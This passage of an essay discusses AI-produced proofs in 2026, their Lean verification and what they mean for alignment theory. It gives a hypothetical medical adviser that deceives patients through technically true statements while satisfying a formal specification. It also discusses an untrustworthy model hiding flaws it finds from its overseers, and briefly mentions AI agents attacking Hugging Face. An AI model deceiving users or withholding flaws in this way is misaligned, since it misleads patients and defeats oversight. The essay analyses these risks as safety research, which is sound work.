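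According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky had two replies. AI might develop so fast that people would have little time to use the better tools before they faced a dangerous system. It also wasn't clear that anyone could build an AI that was both safe and extremely helpful with these problems. He guessed that a question-answering AI with no goals would take 50 years longer to develop than a safe AI with goals. He expected people and AIs to build advanced AI together, and he didn't see how an AI without goals could help design anything. Steinhardt pointed out that programmers already had software to help them, including proof assistants.

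Yudkowsky had allowed one exception earlier in the conversation. If part of an AI only searches for proofs, he said, it doesn't matter what produces them, as long as it isn't a hostile superintelligence that can break out and destroy the rest of the system. Guaranteed safe AI relies on the same idea, that people can safely use proofs from an AI they don't trust.

### What AI proved in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, and followed it with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million Millennium Prize. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

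On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all produced by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI published results on roughly one in eleven. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that an average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computation at $100 to $1,000.

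About 42% of the main results came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs without Lean versions may contain serious errors (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

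One of the most striking claims, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, now has strong support. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI claimed in a manuscript that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and an outside check reproduced the manuscript's Lean proof. In November, a verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis showed that every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, which implies OpenAI's result.

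The proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, is much less well established. Nobody had verified it by late November. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the proof had simplified his own work, but he didn't know whether anyone understood it (72news.ru's *FT* (2026)).

### Checking 17 million lines

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann Hypothesis after working on it with Claude for about six weeks. He steered the search towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*). He admits he doesn't yet understand the whole proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

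The proof has 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read, but volunteers certified it within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
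- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several independent programs checked it.

The volunteers ran the last check on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have interfered. These conditions are very close to those in Yudkowsky's exception. The volunteers could trust the result without knowing what Claude wanted, or whether it wanted anything.

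They did need to trust the checking software. In September the security company Trail of Bits reported a bug that let Lean accept a bogus short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026)). Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Two of the programs that checked Alpöge's proof come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

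Yudkowsky had compared building a safe AI without theory to building a theorem-prover without knowing how an ideal one would work. Contrary to what this comparison suggests, companies trained excellent theorem-provers in 2026 without a theory of how they work inside. But nobody could have checked 17 million lines if logicians had not already defined exactly what counts as a proof. A formal theory of correct answers was therefore very useful for systems built by trial and error, which is roughly what Soares and Fallenstein hoped theory would do for general AI.

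### What a verified proof leaves unchecked

A valid Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying explanation is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* using the school-level claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that relied on an incorrect factorization, (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the original expression equals 1, but this product equals −1. When they asked for a Lean version of the proof, the model returned a valid one with the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof could have concluded that the written argument was correct.

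They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The paper claims that controlling four extra derivatives of a function is enough for one bound, but the Lean code assumes control of five. They don't say the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

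Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguity is in general even harder than telling whether a program will ever stop. People can still check a particular short statement. In November five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. They accepted it after confirming that the Lean code stated the right problem, though they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

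### A correct proof that an adviser is honest

Unlike the Riemann Hypothesis, which was stated in 1859, AI safety has no agreed definition. A dangerous AI could satisfy a badly chosen definition, just as a program that always returns an empty list satisfies a definition of sorting that only requires the output to be in order.

Suppose a company wants to guarantee that its medical adviser never deceives anyone. Its specification requires every sentence the adviser produces to be true according to a database of clinical trials. An AI builds the adviser and proves that it meets the specification, and Lean accepts the proof.

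Now suppose researchers have tested a useless drug in 20 trials. Each trial had a 5% chance of finding a benefit by luck, and one did. The adviser, trained to increase sales, tells a patient, "A controlled trial found that this drug works." The sentence is true. If a trial of a drug that works has an 80% chance of finding a benefit, and the patient thought beforehand that the drug was as likely to work as not, the patient should now believe that it works with probability

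0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.05) = 94%

If the drug worked, about 16 of the 20 trials should have found a benefit. A patient who knew only one had would be almost certain the drug was useless. The adviser has deceived the patient while following a specification meant to rule out deception.

The company could add a rule that the adviser must mention every relevant trial, but the adviser could then put the other 19 in an appendix that patients don't read. The advice would again come with a valid proof, because Lean checks only whether the adviser follows the rules, not whether the rules match what the company means by deception.

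AI could still help improve the definition. The company could ask another model to design an adviser that meets the specification but still deceives people. Someone who might never have thought of the appendix trick would probably recognise it as deceptive on seeing it, so people can check counterexamples to a definition even when they can't prove the definition right.

When a company asks an AI to find flaws in a definition, it matters whether the company can trust the AI. An untrustworthy model could find a flaw and not report it, and the company would see the same result as if there were no flaws. Using several models would help only if they didn't all leave out the same flaw. A sound checker would reject a false proof even from an untrustworthy model, so Yudkowsky's doubt about whether a helpful tool would be safe has much more force for definitions than for proofs.

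His worry about timing has also held up fairly well, because researchers didn't get a long period with excellent tools and no dangerous systems. Karnofsky was right that people would get a much better tool, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result.

### How people and AI divide the work

*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a mathematics paper unrelated to AI safety, gives an unusually clear account of who did what. AI agents based on models from Anthropic and OpenAI found the constructions and proofs, drafted the text, wrote the Lean code and reviewed one another's work. The human author chose the questions and which results to keep, edited the main text, and checked the main definitions and statements in Lean.

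Alignment theorists could work in this way on problems that are already stated precisely. For example, an AI could look for a stronger version of the Alignment Research Center's theorem about very wide random networks. To extend the theorem to trained networks, someone would first have to decide what to assume about them. A correct proof won't help if those assumptions don't hold for real models.

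Most alignment research doesn't end in a theorem, so Lean can't check it. The results of such research are more like those the original authors rejected in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. A program can confirm that an experiment ran, but not that it was the right experiment or that the conclusion follows from the data.

Proofs that nobody understands would also do little to make researchers less confused, which was mostly what MIRI's staff wanted the theory to do. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared OpenAI's Lean proofs with those in Mathlib, which people mostly wrote for others to reuse. One way to shorten a proof is to prove a repeated piece once and refer back to it. Mathlib's proofs achieve 73% of the shortening this makes possible, compared with 31% for OpenAI's. OpenAI's proofs also state many intermediate claims that contribute nothing to the proof. Another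 AI might be able to tidy them up, but theorists would still have to study the result before it changed how they think.

AI may also depend on people for its main ideas. The Yang–Mills proof built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that "ten Balabans" could have finished the proof by the 1990s. He also said that he knows of no comparable starting point for the second half of the problem, which he guesses is still far from solved. Agent foundations looks more like that second half, since its researchers don't agree on the basic concepts.

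There is some evidence against this view. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture about which formulas computers can evaluate efficiently. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which suggests that AI is also creating general tools. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the October problems itself, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI can choose questions too.

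### Whether to do theory now

Someone who spends a year proving a precisely stated theorem now risks having an AI prove it soon afterwards for a few hundred dollars. This gives theorists some reason to stop and wait, but faster proofs speed up only part of their work.

Suppose a safety theory would take a small team 20 years, with 15 spent on proofs and 5 on choosing definitions and judging results. If AI makes the proofs 100 times faster, they take 0.15 years and the whole project takes 5.15, which is only about four times faster. If that AI arrives two years before a dangerous system does, a team that waited for it before starting would finish more than three years after the dangerous system arrives. A team that had already settled the definitions would need less than two months for the proofs.

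The example favours starting early because it treats definitions and proofs as separate work. People often discover that a definition is bad by trying to prove something with it, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did with the Löbian obstacle. With an AI prover, a theorist could try 50 definitions in the time one used to take, so part of the five years' work would go faster too. Karnofsky's point about the laboratory also applies, because theorists can now compare a definition of deception with what real models do. Both are reasons to expect that definitions chosen in 2013 will need a lot of revision.

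Another problem with waiting is that somebody has to be able to judge the results. Number theory has many experts, and they still found the October release overwhelming. Agent foundations has very few, so if a company published 300 AI-written papers on the theory of safe agents, few people could tell which of them used the right definitions, and training more people to do so would take years.

There is therefore a strong case for waiting for AI systems to produce long proofs of settled statements, but only a weak case for waiting for them to decide what to prove. The weak case would become stronger if AI systems proposed definitions of safety that held up when independent people and models tried to break them, and that could then be used to predict unnoticed failures in trained networks.
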